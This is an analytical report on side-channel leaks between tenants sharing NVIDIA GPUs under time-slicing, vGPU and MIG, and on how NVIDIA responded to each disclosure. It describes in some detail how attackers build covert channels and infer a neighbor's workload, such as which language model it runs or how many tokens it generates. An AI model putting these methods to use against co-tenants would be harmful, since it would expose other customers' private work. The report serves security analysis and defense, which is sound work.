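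A complete fix for this leak would undo some of the benefit of sharing. Hiding how long a program needs the GPU would require every turn to last equally long, whether or not the program had work to do. A program with 0.5 milliseconds of work would then hold the GPU for 2.1 milliseconds and leave it idle for about three quarters of that time.

NVIDIA's answer concerns eliminating the leak entirely, but Kim and colleagues also propose partial measures. NVIDIA could make the CUDA timer less precise or restrict who can use it, although an attacker might find another clock. It could also vary the maximum length of a turn, so that a 2.5-millisecond loop no longer captures exactly one of the victim's turns. NVIDIA's vehicle software, DRIVE OS, already allows three maximums, depending on a program's priority. Kim and colleagues do not measure how well these changes would work or how much they would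 slow the GPU, and they report no response from NVIDIA to these proposals.

One of their suggestions, giving every tenant the same number of Kubernetes replicas, probably would not work. It assumes that each replica corresponds to a turn of fixed length, but the GPU divides its time among processes, not replicas. Equal replicas also would not make a program keep the GPU after it runs out of work.

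MIG should stop the attack, because programs in different instances do not take turns. Kim and colleagues also recommend it, as long as the attacker cannot get a program into the victim's instance. But none of the three cards they tested supports MIG, so owners of those cards would have to buy a different GPU to follow NVIDIA's advice. Confidential computing would help only if it also gave the tenant its own GPU or MIG instance, because encrypting data does not change how long a turn lasts.

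### How the reply compares with the manuals

The leak crosses no boundary that NVIDIA declares for time-slicing. NVIDIA promises separate address spaces, and the attacker stays within its own. NVIDIA also promises each process an equal share of time, but a process with little to do does not use its whole share, and the attacker measures how much it uses. According to the researchers, NVIDIA conceded that the threat is real and that some users should protect themselves. Nothing in their account indicates that NVIDIA argued that time-slicing works as described, though it could have.

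NVIDIA's reply is therefore more useful to an operator than its manual. In the time-slicing guide, NVIDIA does not advise people with sensitive work to choose another mode. That advice appears in the ethics section of a research paper, where few administrators will look.

The omission matters because experts have treated time-slicing as the safe choice for tenants who do not trust each other. *Guardian* (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2024) presents software designed to let such tenants run side by side on one GPU. It rejects MPS for this purpose because of its weak fault isolation, and describes time-slicing as protected because only one context is active at a time and a program that strays outside its memory does not bring down the others. It explicitly excludes side channels from its analysis. Its judgment is reasonable for crashes and memory contents, but an operator who moved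 AI training jobs from MPS to time-slicing on that basis would expose them to the turn-length attack, which MPS happens to block between CUDA programs.

### The leak that NVIDIA fixed

In October 2018, Hoda Naghibijouybari and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside published *Rendered Insecure*, a paper on side channels in NVIDIA GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Et Tu, GPU?* reported that attackers could use these channels to compromise passwords, track someone's browsing and work out the structure of a secret neural network. The attacks relied partly on performance counters, running totals of GPU events that developers use to find out why a program is slow. At the time, ordinary users could also read these counters, and the totals changed with the activity of other programs on the same GPU.

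NVIDIA (2018) announced on November 9 that it would fix the issue in a driver release. It assigned the flaw CVE-2018-6260 and described it as possible access to application data "through a side channel exposed by the GPU performance counters". The updated drivers followed in February 2019. According to release notes quoted in the forum post *Latest Nvidia Drivers Patch Security Vulnerabilities*, administrators had to install them and also separately turn off ordinary users' access to the counters.

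NVIDIA fixed the leak despite scoring its severity at only 2.2 out of 10. Ubuntu's *CVE-2018-6260* (2018) lists the same flaw at 5.5. NVIDIA assumed that an attack is difficult, needs some action by another user and exposes limited information, while the higher score assumes that an attack is easy, needs no such action and exposes a great deal.

NVIDIA could fix the leak mainly because the attacker relied on performance counters, and access to those can be restricted. Most programs never read the counters, so the restriction doesn't affect ordinary users, and developers who need them can ask an administrator for access. The fix didn't change the chip, so programs still competed for the same caches and memory, but an attacker could no longer read the counter totals directly. The turn-length attack, by contrast, needs only a clock. Ordinary programs need clocks too, and if NVIDIA restricted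 one, an attacker could look for another.

NVIDIA's current manuals promise no side-channel isolation to programs that take turns on a GPU, yet NVIDIA treated the counter leak between such programs as a vulnerability. So a broken promise does not explain the difference between the two cases either. The burden of a fix explains the two outcomes better than severity or documentation does, but this is an inference from two cases almost eight years apart, and NVIDIA gave no reason in its 2018 notice for acting.

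Kim and colleagues describe a 2020 attack that got around the fix. Junyi Wei and colleagues installed an older, unpatched driver in their own virtual machine, which required no special access. This let them read the counters again and infer details of neural networks that another virtual machine was training on the same GPU. A tenant in a container cannot undo the fix this way because the operator controls the driver, but a tenant with a virtual machine may be able to unless the operator blocks old drivers.

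### Sharing in NVIDIA's Rowhammer guidance

NVIDIA has mentioned sharing in its guidance on Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts data instead of inferring it. The attacker accesses some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighboring rows, which may hold another tenant's data. After *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated this on an NVIDIA GPU, NVIDIA advised owners to turn on error correction, which the GPUHammer website says can slow AI inference by up to 10%. *GPUThor* (2026) then defeated error correction on workstation GPUs, and its threat model includes an attacker who takes turns with the victim on a cloud GPU. NVIDIA updated its guidance in August 2026. A summary by OSG (2026), which supports a network of research computing sites, includes the advice to "review GPU-sharing, tenancy, and workload-isolation controls" but does not single out time-slicing, MPS or any other mode. The GPUThor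 researchers themselves tell operators not to share a physical GPU among untrusted tenants, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. EGI SVG's *HIGH risk GPUBreach vulnerability* (2026) had given research computing sites in Europe similar advice in April.

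## Why did NVIDIA call a leak between virtual machines "not a bug"?

NVIDIA makes stronger isolation claims for vGPU than for plain time-slicing. But at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Jin and colleagues showed that one VM can infer what another on the same GPU is doing, because the two take turns using the same last-level TLB. They report that NVIDIA determined the issue is not a bug, but they don't give NVIDIA's reasoning. The most likely explanation is that the TLB works as NVIDIA designed it and a good fix needs new chips, though other explanations are possible.

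### How one VM watches another

The researchers used an NVIDIA A10, a common choice for clouds that rent out shares of a GPU. Its last-level TLB has 256 sets of eight entries each. The attack applies Prime+Probe to these sets. The attacker fills them with its own translations during one turn and times its reads in the next. Slow reads show which of these translations the victim's programs displaced in between.

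Taking turns does not prevent this, because the TLB keeps its contents when the GPU switches VMs, but it does give the attacker less detail. A typical turn in the researchers' tests lasted about 2 milliseconds, long enough for a game to touch nearly every set, so knowing only whether the victim used a set reveals little. The researchers therefore estimated how many of the eight entries in each set the victim had displaced. One round of filling and checking took about 3 milliseconds.

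The data caches also keep their contents between turns, but they are less useful to an attacker because a busy program can replace everything in a cache within one turn. The TLB fills more slowly because each entry covers a large amount of memory. The researchers also found that programs under vGPU use the same virtual addresses every time they run. Address space layout randomization (ASLR), a common defense that moves a program's data to new addresses at each start, had no effect there, although it can work on a GPU without vGPU. The same activity therefore leaves a similar pattern in the TLB each time, which the attacker can learn to recognize.

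The attacker needs only an ordinary rented VM without special privileges, and the attack requires no software flaw and no malware on the victim's machine. But the attacker's VM must share a physical GPU with the victim's, which the researchers assume instead of demonstrating. They ran both demonstrations on their own server, where each VM had 8 of the A10's 24 gigabytes of memory. They argue that real clouds have little enough other activity for the attack to work, because few tenants share each GPU and many leave as soon as their work is done. Recordings they made on rented Azure and Alibaba machines support this, but they did not try to spy on another customer there.

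### Hidden players and web pages

The first demonstration was a way to cheat at Counter-Strike 2, a shooting game in which players often hide behind a wall and wait for an opponent. The victim plays on a rented VM. The attacker plays in the same match and rents another VM on the same GPU to run the attack.

A player who stands still gives the GPU less new scenery to draw, so the attacker can tell from the TLB whether the victim is waiting or moving. Locating a waiting victim is harder. The attacker measures the TLB for five seconds while approaching a likely hiding place, then for five more after stepping into the area the victim would be facing, with a wall still between them. The two measurements differ more if the victim is there than if the hiding place is empty. Modern game engines don't draw a player behind a wall, but the researchers suspect the engine still does a little work on the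 GPU to check whether that player is visible.

They tried this on four maps with six hiding places each. The table shows how much the two measurements differed:

| Map | At the victim's hiding place | Largest difference elsewhere | Threshold for a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient | 0.141 | 0.016 | 0.10 |
| Dust 2 | 0.126 | 0.024 | 0.10 |
| Inferno | 0.157 | 0.024 | 0.10 |
| Mirage | 0.062 | 0.008 | 0.03 |

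The method picked the right place on every map, but four successes are too few to give a reliable error rate. The attacker also has to find out beforehand which TLB sets are informative on each map. Cheating at a game is a minor threat, but the result shows that the measurement is sensitive enough to detect the work a GPU does for a character it never draws.

The second demonstration is more worrying for ordinary customers. The victim used a virtual desktop and opened one of 100 popular websites in the Edge browser. The researchers had recorded 100 visits to each site on a VM of their own and trained a classifier on the recordings. (The paper gives a total of 5,000 recordings, but 100 visits to each of 100 sites would make 10,000.) They tested the classifier on 20 visits to each site from the victim's VM. It identified the site correctly 91% of the time on average, compared with 1% for random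 guessing. It recognized 44 sites every time, and its lowest accuracy was 45%, for two sites. Some of its mistakes confused sites owned by the same company, such as outlook.com and live.com.

Accuracy was 92.3% when the researchers trained and tested on recordings from the same VM, so moving to a different VM barely reduced it. As in the turn-length attack by Kim and colleagues, the victim visited only sites on the attacker's list. It would be harder to identify the sites visited by someone who browses the whole web.

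### What the attack could reveal about AI jobs

Neither victim was running AI, and an AI job uses the TLB differently. Under vGPU, CUDA programs get memory in 2-megabyte pages, while graphics programs can get 64-kilobyte pages. Each TLB entry covers 16 neighboring pages, so it covers 32 megabytes of an AI program's memory but only 1 megabyte of a graphics program's. An AI job that fills an 8-gigabyte VM needs only about 256 entries, an average of one per set, so the attacker would get much less detail about it than about a game.

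Even imprecise measurements can reveal what another MIG instance is running. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) monitored the last-level TLB from one instance while another started training a neural network, and could tell which of six machine learning frameworks, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, the other instance was using. Their classifier made no mistakes in tests with 100 recordings of each framework, though they call the study preliminary. It relied on the first 30 seconds of each job, because after that programs rarely used the last-level TLB. Smaller TLBs inside each MIG instance already held the translations they needed.

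That limit may not apply to time-sliced vGPU. VMs take turns using the whole chip, including its smaller TLBs, so another VM can push an AI job's translations out of those too. The job would then have to go back to the last-level TLB on its next turn, and an attacker might be able to watch it long after it has started, though nobody appears to have tested this.

In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) got much closer to the content of an AI job. They attacked DeepSeek-V2 Lite, a language model with 64 subnetworks ("experts") in each expert layer. The model activates six of them for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, they used the last-level TLB to identify the active experts, with an error rate of 3.4%. The choice of experts depends on the text, so it reveals something about what the model is writing. But their attacker could read from the memory that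 held the model's weights and time the reads. A vGPU tenant can't do that to a neighbor, because each VM has its own memory.

AI jobs on vGPU may also leak information through the length of their turns. Jin and colleagues could measure another VM's turns from inside their own. The lengths varied under the default scheduler, partly with the other VM's workload, but hardly at all under the two strict schedulers. Kim and colleagues used varying turn lengths to recognize neural networks on GPUs without vGPU. A strict scheduler should therefore block that attack, but it would leave the TLB leak open.

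A neighbor could plausibly learn which framework an AI job uses, and perhaps which well-known model it runs. The TLB holds addresses, not data, so the attack cannot copy a model's weights or read a prompt directly. *MoEcho* recovers part of a prompt indirectly, but whether this attack could do the same on vGPU is an open question.

### What NVIDIA decided

Jin and colleagues reported the leak to NVIDIA and gave its developers working attack code. After deciding that the leak was "not a bug", NVIDIA lifted its embargo on March 21, 2025. It also told the researchers it would improve TLB isolation in its newer GPU architectures. The researchers have since published their code, so others can use it to check the result or misuse it in attacks.

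The paper covers this in a few lines and leaves out when the embargo began, who at NVIDIA made the decision and what they considered. "Not a bug" is the researchers' paraphrase, and NVIDIA's own wording may have been more careful.

NVIDIA already knew that tenants can share a last-level TLB, because Zhang and colleagues had reported in October 2022 that MIG does not divide it. NVIDIA told them it had opened a ticket for its development team, but they had heard nothing more by the time they published. Zhenkai Zhang co-wrote both papers, so this account of how NVIDIA handled TLB reports comes largely from one group of researchers.

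### What "not a bug" could mean

An engineer might call something a bug only if it behaves differently from its design. By that standard NVIDIA is right, because a TLB is supposed to keep recent translations and replace old ones, and this one did. NVIDIA's remark about newer architectures fits this reading, since a company can improve a design without admitting that the old one was faulty.

NVIDIA may instead have meant that it never promised to prevent this kind of leak. In its vGPU manuals, it promises separate memory and fault isolation but does not mention side channels. It describes the isolation of time-sliced vGPU only as "Temporal". This argument would be weaker for vGPU than it was for MPS, which NVIDIA used to recommend only for cooperating programs. Cloud companies sell vGPU to strangers, and NVIDIA has marked it as suitable for multiple tenants. The paper does not indicate that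 NVIDIA cited its documentation.

NVIDIA may also have thought the leak too minor to matter. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports that in a later case, NVIDIA did not consider a leak between MIG instances a security issue, partly because the leaked information was coarse-grained. Outsiders can test a reason like that, and the researchers dispute part of NVIDIA's answer. The vGPU case has no stated reason to test, and we shouldn't assume that the one given for the MIG leak applies.

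Finally, NVIDIA may have called the leak "not a bug" because it had no practical patch and wanted to close the report. That would explain why it ended the embargo then, since there was no fix to wait for.

NVIDIA treats some leaks and disturbances under vGPU as unacceptable. CIRCL's *CVE-2021-1087* (2021) lists a flaw in the vGPU manager that could leak information useful for defeating ASLR. NIST's *CVE-2021-1121* (2021) describes another that could let one vGPU starve others on the same GPU of resources. Both flaws were in NVIDIA's software, which it can patch, whereas the TLB is part of the chip. This difference is the main reason to favor the first and last readings. The two are compatible, since NVIDIA could have seen the leak as a property of the hardware that it could improve only in a later design. But two CVE entries are weak evidence of how NVIDIA classifies reports, and neither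 flaw was a timing side channel.

The attack could work under any of these readings, so "not a bug" doesn't mean that a customer's neighbors can't see anything.

### What a fix would cost

NVIDIA could stop the attack on existing GPUs by clearing the TLB at the end of every turn. The attacker would then find all its translations gone each time, whatever the victim had done. Only NVIDIA can make this change, because its vGPU software is closed. Every program would then have to look up its translations again in each turn, which Jin and colleagues expect to slow GPUs significantly. They doubt that the fix is practical, but they report no measurement of the slowdown.

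A rough calculation shows how much time an AI job might lose in the worst case. An 8-gigabyte VM has 4,096 pages of 2 megabytes. Zhang and colleagues found that a read on an A30 took at least 400 cycles longer when no TLB held the translation. Looking up all 4,096 pages one after another would therefore add about 1.6 million cycles, over 40% of a typical turn of 3.67 million cycles. The real loss should be far smaller, because a GPU handles many lookups at once and a job may not touch all its memory in one turn. Graphics programs could lose more than AI jobs, since they may have 32 times as many pages for the same amount of memory.

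Longer turns would reduce the slowdown. If an administrator raised the turn length from 2.08 to 30 milliseconds, the GPU would clear its TLB about one-fourteenth as often. But each VM would wait longer for its next turn, which someone playing a game or using a virtual desktop would notice. NVIDIA could also make clearing optional and let operators decide which customers need it. Without measurements, it's hard to accept the slowdown as a reason not to offer clearing.

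New chips could solve the problem more efficiently. One design the researchers recommend gives each tenant a fixed part of the TLB. Another fills the TLB partly at random, so that changes in it no longer match what the victim did. Neither design can help GPUs that customers already own. Dividing the TLB also leaves each tenant with fewer entries. If three VMs split the A10's 2,048 entries equally, a graphics program would have translations for about 680 megabytes at a time, compared with 2 gigabytes now. An AI job that needs 256 entries would still fit easily.

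Some evidence suggests that a protected TLB need not be slow. *ShareMMU* (2026) describes a translation unit shared by several accelerators whose users don't trust each other. The version that resists side channels was about 2.8% slower than an unprotected system, compared with about 1.7% for the version that doesn't. That unit sits outside the GPU, so the figures are only weak evidence of how much protection would slow a TLB inside one.

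Tenants can try to protect a sensitive job by running an extra thread alongside it that reads from random addresses spread across the TLB's sets. These reads add noise that blurs the job's pattern, but they use some of the tenant's own memory and computing time. The researchers did not test how well this works, and an attacker who can watch the same activity many times may be able to average out the noise.

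They also suggest that a tenant could watch for an attack by checking whether its own translations keep disappearing, then pause its work or move to another machine. They say such frequent misses are extremely rare under normal conditions. But in their own demonstrations, an ordinary game and an ordinary browser displaced enough translations to be detected, so a tenant sharing a GPU with a busy gamer could get many false alarms.

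Zhang and colleagues built a similar defense for MIG, in which a guard program monitors the last-level TLB and floods it with noise when it detects an attack. The guard did not slow a neighbor's training job, but it occupied a whole MIG instance. Under time-sliced vGPU, a guard would also use time slices that could have gone to paying customers.

Today, an operator with A10s can completely stop the leak between tenants only by giving each customer a whole GPU, but the operator then loses the savings from sharing.

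### What NVIDIA has published since

NVIDIA appears not to have published a security notice about the vGPU leak or explained its decision. Gu and colleagues cite NVIDIA as saying it has mitigated the TLB side channel on Hopper, the generation after the A10's. They also report that NVIDIA told them its still newer Blackwell GPUs have stronger MIG isolation. Both remarks come from a discussion of MIG, so they don't show whether VMs that take turns on a whole Hopper or Blackwell GPU can still spy on each other through the TLB.

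An NVIDIA white paper on confidential computing with Hopper and Blackwell has a section on side-channel attacks that covers remote management hardware, debugging ports and performance counters, but not TLBs. The modes the paper describes give whole GPUs to a single VM, so this leak can't occur because VMs don't share a GPU.

Customers with virtual desktops can now use MIG on some newer GPUs. MIG did not support graphics when Jin and colleagues wrote their paper, so the victims in their demonstrations could not have used it instead. With vGPU 19.0, NVIDIA introduced the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell series as its first MIG-capable GPUs for both graphics and computing. NVIDIA's *Scaling the AI-Ready Data Center* describes a smaller model, the RTX PRO 4500, which supports up to two instances. NVIDIA's list of the resources dedicated to each instance omits the TLB, as the list in the MIG guide does.

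## What happened when leaks were found in MIG, the mode with the strongest promise?

NVIDIA promises more isolation for MIG than for any other sharing mode, so it is harder for the company to dismiss a leak between MIG instances as expected behavior. Four studies from 2023 to 2026 describe such leaks. Whether each leak broke a promise depends on which of NVIDIA's statements is applied. NVIDIA's list of the parts that every instance has to itself includes the L2 cache but not the last-level TLB or the PCIe link. NVIDIA also claims more broadly that each instance has an isolated path through the entire memory system and that one client cannot affect another's work. Only one of the four leaks goes through a part on the list, but all four are hard to reconcile with the broader claims.

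### A TLB that every instance uses

The oldest of these leaks uses the last-level TLB. Zhang and colleagues first mapped the TLBs of an A30 and an A100 with MIG turned off. They changed an entry in the page table while the TLB still held the old translation, read some other addresses, and then used the changed address again. The GPU went to the new location only if the other reads had pushed the old translation out of the TLB. They then repeated the measurements inside a MIG instance and found that the last-level TLB was the same size, though it would have been smaller if the instance had only its own share.

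They used this TLB to build a covert channel between instances. On these GPUs, the TLB has two halves, each with a small buffer for the last eight translations that one of its sets pushed out. The receiver keeps reading 11 pages that belong in one set of the first half and 11 that belong in one set of the second. A set holds only eight translations, so the receiver also depends on the buffers. To send a 0, the sender reads 11 pages of its own that belong in the first half, which clears the receiver's translations from that half's buffer. The receiver's reads there then take more than 1,250 cycles instead of fewer than 850. To send a 1, the sender does the same to the second half.

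In the lab, the channel carried 31 kilobits a second with about 0.2% errors. The researchers also tried it on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rented out MIG instances. They opened several accounts and got three instances on the same A100. The channel was as fast there as in the lab, even while a third tenant trained a neural network, since training rarely uses the last-level TLB. When the sender shared its own instance with a program training ResNet-50, a neural network, the two had to take turns and the rate fell to about 25 kilobits a second.

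At that rate, malicious code hidden in the victim's software could copy out the trained ResNet-50, about 100 megabytes, in roughly nine hours, and an encryption key in about a hundredth of a second. But an attacker who can plant code in the victim's software can often send the data over the internet, so the channel matters mainly to customers who cut their jobs off from the network.

Zhang and colleagues call the undivided TLB a design flaw. NVIDIA's claim about the entire memory system supports that view, because the GPU uses its TLBs when it accesses memory. A careful customer might have noticed that the list omits TLBs, but could not have known what the omission meant because NVIDIA had not disclosed how its TLBs work.

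NVIDIA opened a ticket after the researchers' report in October 2022 and, according to Gu and colleagues, later said that Hopper GPUs mitigate the leak. The H100, the first Hopper GPU, also came out in 2022. If the protection is part of the chip, NVIDIA probably designed it before the report arrived, which would mean that its engineers already saw the TLB as a weak point. If NVIDIA's statement is correct, the leak no longer affects customers on newer GPUs, but it remains on A30s and A100s.

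### The link to the rest of the machine

The MIG leak in *Veiled Pathways* runs through the PCIe link between the GPU and the CPU. The researchers divided an A100 into seven instances and timed how long one took to copy data from the CPU. The time rose roughly linearly with the number of other instances copying at once. A sender can therefore signal a 1 by copying data and a 0 by staying idle. This channel reached 6.8 kilobits a second with 3.3% errors.

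The researchers could also tell which of 12 language models a neighbor was running, with 93.75% accuracy versus about 8% for random guessing. The victim in this test kept its model's weights in CPU memory and sent them over the link as needed, a technique for models too big for GPU memory. But all 12 were small models, such as BERT and GPT-2, which would fit in a 10-gigabyte instance, so few users would run them this way. Gu and colleagues point out that a model that fits in GPU memory hardly uses the link while it answers prompts.

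The attacker in this test called a function in NVIDIA's monitoring library that reports how much data is crossing the link, instead of timing anything. It could call the function every 20 milliseconds without administrator rights. NVIDIA could presumably restrict the function without changing the chip, as it restricted the performance counters in 2019. The covert channel would still work, because it needs only a clock, and an attacker could perhaps recognize models by timing too.

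The PCIe link is not on NVIDIA's list, so the leak doesn't cross a boundary that NVIDIA clearly declared. But the slowdown conflicts with the claim that one client cannot affect another's work.

The researchers told NVIDIA about their findings in February 2024 and say only that it acknowledged receipt. One remedy they discuss is giving each instance a fixed share of the link's bandwidth, but an idle tenant's share would then go unused.

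### How a memory barrier reaches the neighbor's cache

The L2 cache is on NVIDIA's list, which makes the leak that Gu and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in August 2026 the most awkward for NVIDIA. The leak involves memory barriers. A GPU may carry out a program's reads and writes out of order because that is often faster. A memory barrier is an instruction that makes earlier reads and writes finish before later ones start. For example, a program needs a barrier between writing a result and setting a flag that tells other threads the result is ready.

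Gu and colleagues created two instances on an H100. In one, they ran a program that only counted upward and used NVIDIA's profiler to measure its L2 cache activity. The profiler recorded about 1,000 barrier requests. When a program in the other instance repeatedly launched kernels, the number rose to about 42,000. Programs that issued barriers directly had a similar effect. The researchers conclude that a barrier in one instance very likely triggers an operation in the L2 slices of every instance on the GPU, and that the profiler wrongly attributes these operations to whatever program it is profiling.

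Most AI programs rarely issue barriers themselves, but on an H100, launching a kernel triggers some automatically, as do certain calls that copy, clear or free GPU memory. One run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, launched about 19,000 kernels and made fewer than 1,000 of those memory calls, so most of the barriers a neighbor could notice come from kernel launches.

An attacker usually can't use the profiler, which needs special privileges, so the researchers looked for a timing signal. Their attacker issues thousands of reads at once and measures how long they take. When the neighbor is launching kernels continuously, the reads take about 0.7% longer, or roughly 11 cycles on top of nearly 1,600. Ordinary reads slow down by almost as much, but their times vary too widely for the difference to be useful. The attack instead uses another kind of read that NVIDIA GPUs support, apparently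 meant for programs that need stricter ordering, because its timing is much steadier.

The number of barriers depends only on how often the victim's program launches kernels, not on their size. The attacker therefore sees when the program starts new work, but none of its data.

### What the launches give away

Different language models launch kernels with different timing. Gu and colleagues made 300 three-second recordings of each of 20 models from the public library Hugging Face, varying the prompts, and trained a classifier on the recordings. Its average F1 score was 94%. The attacker needs a list of candidate models, as in the turn-length attack on time-slicing, but such a list could be useful because many people run well-known public models.

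The attacker can also measure how much a model writes. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once (the prefill stage) and then generates its answer one token at a time (the decode stage). Prefill kernels run longer, so launches are farther apart and the signal is weaker than in the decode stage, where launches come in quick succession. The attacker can see when decoding begins and measure how long it lasts.

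With GPT-Neo 1.3B on the researchers' machine, each token took about 0.06 seconds. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the attacker got the exact token count 97.4% of the time. The attacker could also estimate the prompt's length from the prefill stage, though this is very difficult with some models, such as Llama 3.2 1B, whose prefill stage is extremely short.

The number of tokens doesn't reveal an answer's content, but it can hint at the task. A summary usually has a long input and a short output, while a request to write something new usually has a short input and a long output. The leak could be more serious where a model chooses among a few standard replies of different lengths, because the length might then identify the reply. Gu and colleagues did not test this.

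An attacker can also use the same signal to learn about programs other than language models. When the victim searched one of five known social network graphs, the attacker identified the graph with an F1 score of 98.4%. The size and structure of a graph affect how many kernels the search launches and how long each one runs.

### Where the attack weakens

The attacker can match each answer's length to its prompt only when the victim processes one prompt at a time. Many services process prompts in batches, which makes the signal drop at several points as the answers finish and reveals only a set of lengths. Gu and colleagues argue that people use MIG mostly for light loads, where a batch size of one is common. That is plausible for someone who rents a small instance for personal use, but the researchers give no figures on how customers use MIG, and a company that serves many users from one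 instance would have good reason to batch prompts.

Other tenants also add noise, because their barriers look the same as the victim's. The researchers measured this effect only for their covert channel, which carries up to 1.57 kilobits a second when nobody else uses the GPU. One other program launching 3,000 kernels a second cut that to 0.97 kilobits, and two such programs cut it to 0.77. The channel is still useful at half its capacity, but the accuracy of the language model attacks on a GPU with several busy tenants is unknown.

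On the older A30 and A100, barriers also cross between instances, but launching a kernel doesn't trigger them. Two cooperating programs can still communicate, but the attacks on language models fail. A program that frequently copies data between the CPU and GPU might still reveal its activity. In this respect, the newer version of MIG, which NVIDIA extended to support confidential computing, leaks more than the original.

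The H200 behaved like the H100. Gu and colleagues also tested several drivers released between August 2024 and July 2025 and found no difference, so updating drivers during that period gave customers no protection.

### Did this leak cross a declared boundary?

Gu and colleagues confirmed that the division of the L2 cache mostly works. A program's ordinary reads and writes never pushed another instance's data out of the cache, so Prime+Probe fails between instances. NVIDIA could argue that it promised each tenant a fixed amount of cache and bandwidth, and that a 0.7% delay takes away neither.

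Gu and colleagues describe one exception in an appendix. When a program in any instance destroys its GPU context, as normally happens when the program ends, the GPU empties the L2 cache of every instance. They doubt that an attacker could learn much from this, because programs start and end rarely. But a hostile tenant could start and stop a program repeatedly to keep emptying its neighbors' caches. The researchers do not measure how much this would slow the neighbors down, but it does let one client affect another's work through a cache that NVIDIA says it has divided.

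NVIDIA has also come closer to promising side-channel isolation here than in any other case. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA claims in its white paper on confidential computing that the design mitigates cache side channels, and it lists MIG with confidential computing among the official configurations. They could not test the attack on that configuration because NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that supported it. On an H100 with ordinary MIG, the leak crosses the boundary around the L2 cache, but it is still unknown whether it also breaks the more explicit promise about side channels.

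### The replies from NVIDIA and AMD

NVIDIA acknowledged Gu and colleagues' report, which it kept under embargo until October 13, 2025, but gave them no details of any plan to mitigate the leak on Hopper. It said briefly that Blackwell's stronger MIG isolation weakens the attacker's signal relative to the noise. Gu and colleagues did not test a Blackwell GPU, and an attacker can often make up for a weaker signal by measuring for longer.

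Nothing in their account indicates that NVIDIA disputed the finding or called it harmless. But the embargo doesn't show that NVIDIA considered the leak a bug, because NVIDIA also embargoed the vGPU leak before deciding that it was not one.

It's unclear whether NVIDIA could fix the H100 in software. An A100 launches kernels without triggering these barriers, so perhaps a new driver could avoid some of them on Hopper too. But Hopper may need them for features that the A100 lacks, and the researchers do not examine this.

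In the meantime, tenants have to protect themselves, and the available defenses have significant drawbacks. A tenant can rent a second instance and have it issue barriers at random. This hides the real launches, but the tenant pays for hardware that does no useful work. Adding random barriers to the tenant's own program avoids the second instance, but slows reads and writes within the same instance far more than it slows a neighbor's. The tenant can also combine many short kernels into a few long ones, but this takes substantial engineering, especially for programs that depend on NVIDIA's closed libraries, which launch short kernels of their own.

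AMD offers a similar way to divide its MI300X GPU, called Core Partitioned X-celerator (CPX). Gu and colleagues had no AMD GPU to test, so they do not claim that CPX leaks, but they sent AMD their findings. AMD investigated internally and told them it planned a security brief advising customers to keep following established best practices against side channels. Gu and colleagues do not report whether AMD found the leak on its own hardware.

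That advice would be hard to apply to a language model. The usual practice is to write code whose timing does not depend on secret data, as programmers do for encryption. But the length of a model's answer depends on the prompt, and a service could hide that length only by continuing to compute after short answers end, up to some fixed length. This would waste much of the capacity that sharing was meant to save.

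### Page counters and a common driver on the GH200

The newest of the four studies, *PAGE404* (October 2026), covers a different kind of machine, NVIDIA's GH200. The GH200 combines a CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module, joined by a fast link called NVLink-C2C. The GPU can read CPU memory directly, which is useful when a language model needs more memory than the GPU has. When the GPU reads the same area often, the system moves that data into the GPU's own memory so that later reads are faster.

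Nazaraliyev and colleagues worked out how the GPU selects what to move. It has 256 counters, each tracking reads from a 2-megabyte area of CPU memory. When a count reaches 256, the default limit, the GPU alerts the driver, which moves the 64-kilobyte page that the GPU read last. The counters can't cover all of memory at once, so the GPU reassigns them as programs read new areas. MIG doesn't divide the counters between instances, so reads by a program in one instance can take a counter away from a program in another.

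To exploit this, an attacker reads one of its own pages almost 256 times, waits, and then makes the last few reads. The page moves if its counter has survived, but stays where it is if somebody else's reads took the counter and the count restarted from zero. A covert channel based on this signal carried about 8,500 bits a second with 1.5% errors. Using two groups of counters raised the rate to 15,500 bits a second, with about 5% errors.

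The driver causes a separate leak. Tenants on a GH200 get their MIG instances through containers, and all containers on a machine share one driver. When another tenant's program keeps the driver busy, for instance by allocating memory, the attacker's page takes longer to move. The attacker normally completes 20 to 30 more reads before the move finishes, and it can count the reads beyond that number when the driver is busy. This gave a covert channel of about 8,100 bits a second with 4% errors, but it worked in only about half of attempts because the researchers could not easily control how busy the driver was.

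### What an attacker learns on the GH200

The researchers used both leaks to identify what a neighbor was running:

| The victim's program | Source of the leak | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One of 10 GPU benchmark programs | Counters | 94% |
| One of 25 NVIDIA sample programs | Driver | 94% |
| One of 20 language models | Driver | 94% |
| One of the same 20 models, on another provider's machine | Driver | 72% |
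| One of 25 CPU benchmark programs | Driver | 89% |

The counters track only reads from ordinary CPU memory, so the researchers altered the 10 programs to keep their data there. A program that keeps everything in GPU memory would not show up in the counters.

To test the classifier on another provider's machine, the researchers trained it on CloudLab, a research network, and ran it on a GH200 from the commercial provider Lambda, which had a different driver version. Its 72% accuracy was still far above the 5% expected from guessing, and it is the more realistic figure for an attacker who can't practice on the victim's own machine. In this test the classifier relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, so a service that loaded its model days earlier may be much harder to recognize.

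The result for CPU programs is surprising because the victim does not use the GPU. The paper's explanation seems incomplete. Nazaraliyev and colleagues attribute the delay to a lock that protects a program's record of its own memory, but each program has its own lock, so this does not explain how one tenant's program would delay another's. The measurements could still be right if the delay has another cause.

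The attacker could also estimate how many tokens a language model had processed, prompt and answer combined, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The 20 test prompts were between 8 and 18 tokens long, while the answers ranged from 9 to 128, so the estimate mostly reflects the length of the answer and reveals little about the prompt. Like Gu and colleagues' attack, this one required the victim to process one prompt at a time.

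This estimate calls for caution for two more reasons. The attacker looks for a burst of activity when the victim's program shuts down, but a service that answers many prompts without restarting would not produce one. The final test recordings also appear to come from the same 20 prompts as the training recordings, so the error on new prompts could be larger. Gu and colleagues' attack on the H100 is more precise and does not depend on a shutdown.

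### "Not a security issue"

According to Nazaraliyev and colleagues, NVIDIA said it did not consider their findings a security issue, because the leaked information is coarse-grained and NVLink is not shared across untrusted tenants.

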